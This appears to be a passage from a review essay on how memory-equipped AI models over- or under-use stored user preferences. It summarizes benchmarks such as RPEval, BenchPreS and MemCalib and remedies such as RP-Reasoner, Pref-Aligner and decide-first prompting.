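Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no memory has nothing to overuse. It is almost guaranteed a near-perfect score on irrelevant questions, but it would be useless for questions that depend on the user's history. Some repetition is also appropriate, since a parent who asks ten questions about camping should get ten replies suited to a family. The irrelevant questions give the clearest evidence of overuse, because a good answer about HTTPS, for example, doesn't need the user's recipes.

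Hu and colleagues observed that the more sophisticated systems overused memory more than simple retrieval did. Better recall doesn't explain this for Mem0, which had by far the worst recall and still did worse than simple retrieval on over-personalization. Its recall score is so low that the setup may have been faulty, but a system can clearly bring up the wrong memories without being good at finding the right ones.

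The memory systems usually returned something even when nothing in the user's history was relevant. Most of the entries they retrieved for unrelated questions had low similarity scores, so a stricter cutoff would remove many of them. A cutoff wouldn't help with bait, where the similarity of MemU's entries averaged around 80%. The models gave memories in the prompt more than twice as much attention per token as they gave the question, but this doesn't prove that the attention caused the overuse.

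The remedies that Hu and colleagues tried on GPT-4o-mini had mixed results. One was a reminder to check whether the retrieved memories are relevant. Unlike the reminder in PrefEval, it encourages restraint. This reminder, worked examples and a method that condenses the memories improved the over-personalization score by up to 20.0%, but often lowered recall, by up to 8.5%. Self-criticism and another condensing method kept recall stable but improved the score by at most 6.7%. The recall test, LoCoMo, uses direct questions about the user's past, so the drop in recall doesn't show how much worse the assistant's advice became.

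### Inferring what the user wants

A memory can be similar to a question and still be wrong to use in the answer. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant searches its memory for music preferences, finds this one, and recommends fast tracks. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a test called RPEval from cases like this. In each case, the assistant should either ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or base the answer mainly on it.

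When the right decision was to ignore a preference, people did so 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the models were prompted to judge whether the preference applied. In written answers, the models rarely failed to use a relevant preference. Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four models did worst. These scores are all even percentages, which suggests only about 50 questions per category.

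Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. The model lists several possible aims, each of which would use the stored preferences differently. It then assesses each aim in two ways:

1. It imagines how a user with that aim would word the request, and compares this with what the user really wrote.
2. It judges how plausible the aim is for this user, given only their preferences.

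If i is an aim, q the request and m the stored preferences, the method approximates

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m).

It does this by ranking the aims on both assessments, adding the ranks, and choosing the aim with the lowest total. In the sleep example, calm sounds might rank first for wording and second for plausibility, for a total of 3. Rhythmic music might rank first for plausibility but third for wording, because a user who wanted something so unusual for bedtime would probably have said so. Its total would be 4, so the method would choose calm sounds.

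On RPEval's questions with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24.0% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best of the simpler methods. Feng, Gan and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of bad cases from a large commercial assistant, handling 83.4% of the individual preferences correctly and every preference in 73.4% of the cases. A plain prompt already scored 54.8% and 48.2% on the same cases, so RP-Reasoner fixed about half to two thirds of the remaining errors. Because the test used only bad cases, it doesn't measure how many good replies the method would spoil.

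On those commercial cases, a reminder lowered the share with every preference handled correctly from 48.2% to 12.6% and raised the average severity of the errors from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A reminder that improves answers in PrefEval can therefore make them worse when the main problem is overuse of preferences.

RP-Reasoner reduced overuse but slightly increased under-personalization. It also has a safety weakness, because it assumes that people word their requests to reflect what is important to them. A user with a peanut allergy may ask about a Thai food festival without knowing that the food often contains peanuts. The method could then wrongly treat the allergy as irrelevant because the user didn't mention peanuts. The plausibility ranking might prevent this, but RPEval doesn't separately test for dangers that the user has overlooked.

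### Answering first and adapting afterwards

Pref-Aligner, the remedy that Okite and colleagues propose alongside PERG, uses two models. The first answers the question without access to the user's preferences. The second receives the answer and the preferences and makes light edits if needed, such as shortening a long solution for a user who likes brevity.

The table gives the robustness error, the share of replies that are wrong, ignore the relevant preference, or both.

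| Model | Preferences in the prompt | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

The method mainly prevents wrong answers. For Llama 3 70B, these fell from 5.6% to 1.1%, and they stayed about as low when the list included irrelevant preferences. But if 6.5% of replies failed and only 1.1% were wrong, at least 5.4% must have ignored the preference, compared with 4.4% before. The method therefore seems to have made under-personalization slightly more common for this model.

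The case for editing is that a personalized answer is usually closer in meaning to the generic answer than to the question. Okite and colleagues take this finding from earlier work, and it makes sense for the preferences in PERG, which affect only how an answer is explained.

An allergy can change the answer itself. If the first model writes "Yes, book now", a light edit that adds a peanut warning could be enough. But if the user asks for a week of Thai dinners, the first model may fill the plan with satay and pad thai. The editor would then have to replace most of the meals, check the sauces and perhaps rebuild the shopping list, which amounts to writing a new answer. Nobody has tested Pref-Aligner on questions like this. A safer version would show the first model any trait that could change the content and leave style to the editor, but it would need a way to sort the traits correctly.

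### Telling the model when to hold back

A simpler approach is to have the model reason about whether it needs the user's profile and memories before it answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this two-step method, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalization rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The method helped much less with answers tailored too narrowly to the user's known preferences, a problem that can occur even when the answer never explicitly mentions the user. GPT-5.4 mini's score for avoiding this problem rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, still far below the 86.5 it scored without a profile.

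In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured overuse and underuse together. Their test gives a model the stored details of an invented user and one of 39 formal writing tasks, such as a letter to the tax office. Each user has five style preferences. Bold formatting may suit the letter, but jokes and emojis don't. In one failure, a model opened a message to a property insurer with "It's Rambo here!" because the user likes to go by that name.

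All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so memory wasn't the problem. Gemini 3 Pro barely distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences, using 88.7% of the former and 86.5% of the latter. Yoon and colleagues then told four models to include preferences that fitted the task and suppress the others.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences used, before | After | Suitable preferences used, before | After |
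|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction did much more good than harm, especially for Gemini, whose improper use of preferences fell by 73.7 points while its proper use fell by 3.8. Still, all four models used slightly fewer of the suitable preferences. The test also favours such an instruction because it contains only clear cases, such as not joking with the tax office. It takes more thought to work out that a taste for strong rhythms doesn't apply at bedtime, which may be why a reminder to judge relevance did so badly in RPEval.

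### Can one method reduce both errors?

If a model scores each stored preference and uses those that score above zero, an instruction to be more careful works like subtracting the same amount from every score. Some unsuitable preferences drop below zero, but some suitable ones may too, and the model still ignores every preference it ignored before. To reduce both the use of unsuitable preferences and the neglect of suitable ones, the model has to get better at telling them apart, or at acting on decisions it has already made correctly.

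Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, measured this score directly, as

s = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress),

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to the two labels. Models labeled preferences well when that was their only task. Telling them that they would also have to write an answer pushed the scores towards "Apply", while their ability to separate the two kinds of preference stayed largely the same. On the *BenchPreS* cases, Ministral 8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, and 19% when it had to decide and then answer. Subtracting a constant from every score reduced overuse and largely preserved proper use, but a correction of this kind can't make a model use more of the suitable preferences.

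The model did better when it wrote down its decisions before answering. The table shows scores from 1 to 10 on the *BenchPreS* cases, where higher is better for suitable preferences but worse for unsuitable ones.

| Model | Use of unsuitable preferences, answering directly | Deciding first | Use of suitable preferences, answering directly | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 7.05 | 7.44 |
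| Ministral 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 7.16 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 7.85 | 8.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 8.23 | 6.81 |

Both errors fell for the first three models. Jang and colleagues ran twelve such comparisons across two versions of RPEval. Deciding first reduced overuse in all twelve and improved the use of suitable preferences in seven, although some of those gains were as small as 0.01. The gain for Ministral 14B is the most convincing. Writing "Apply" probably reminds the model of a particular preference, which would explain how a method designed to reduce overuse can also reduce neglect. The result isn't reliable, because Gemma overused preferences much less but also neglected more of the suitable ones.

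Training might help models decide how much each memory should affect an answer. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split each user's stored memories into single facts and labeled how much influence each fact should have on the answer: none, limited support, or control over a main conclusion. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave every fact the right influence in only 28.4% of its replies. It overused at least one fact in 53.3% of replies and underused at least one in 35.8%. Most models tended to overuse facts, while the small Qwen3-8B tended to underuse them.

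When Cao and colleagues trained models with two common methods, one type of error fell and the other rose. They attribute this to the fact that these methods reward or penalize each reply as a whole, even if it uses one fact well and another badly. Their own method, MemCalib-RL, removes a fact from the memory and recalculates the probability of each word in the same reply. For example, if an answer about HTTPS compares encryption to a sealed jar because the user likes cooking, "jar" should become less likely once the cooking fact is removed. The training can then penalize that word without penalizing the rest of the answer. Cao and colleagues report that MemCalib-RL gave the best overall results in three models and a better balance between the two errors, and that the gains carried over to RPEval.

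The right target for such training is partly a matter of taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to learn people's own preferences about memory use. One of its prompts tells the model to personalize its answers even to factual questions, and to omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and including it would mislead. A model that followed this prompt would fail many of *OP-Bench*'s questions, but some users may like that much personalization.

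None of these results shows that a method can reduce both errors after a long stretch of irrelevant conversation. *BenchPreS* and *MemCalib* supply the user's details as stored memory, and RPEval does not cover long conversations. PrefEval, RealPref and *CURATE* put irrelevant material between the trait and the question, but they include only questions to which the trait is relevant. An experimenter could fill this gap by adding a question to each PrefEval item to which the trait is irrelevant, such as the capital of Thailand for the user with a peanut allergy, and testing every remedy on both questions.
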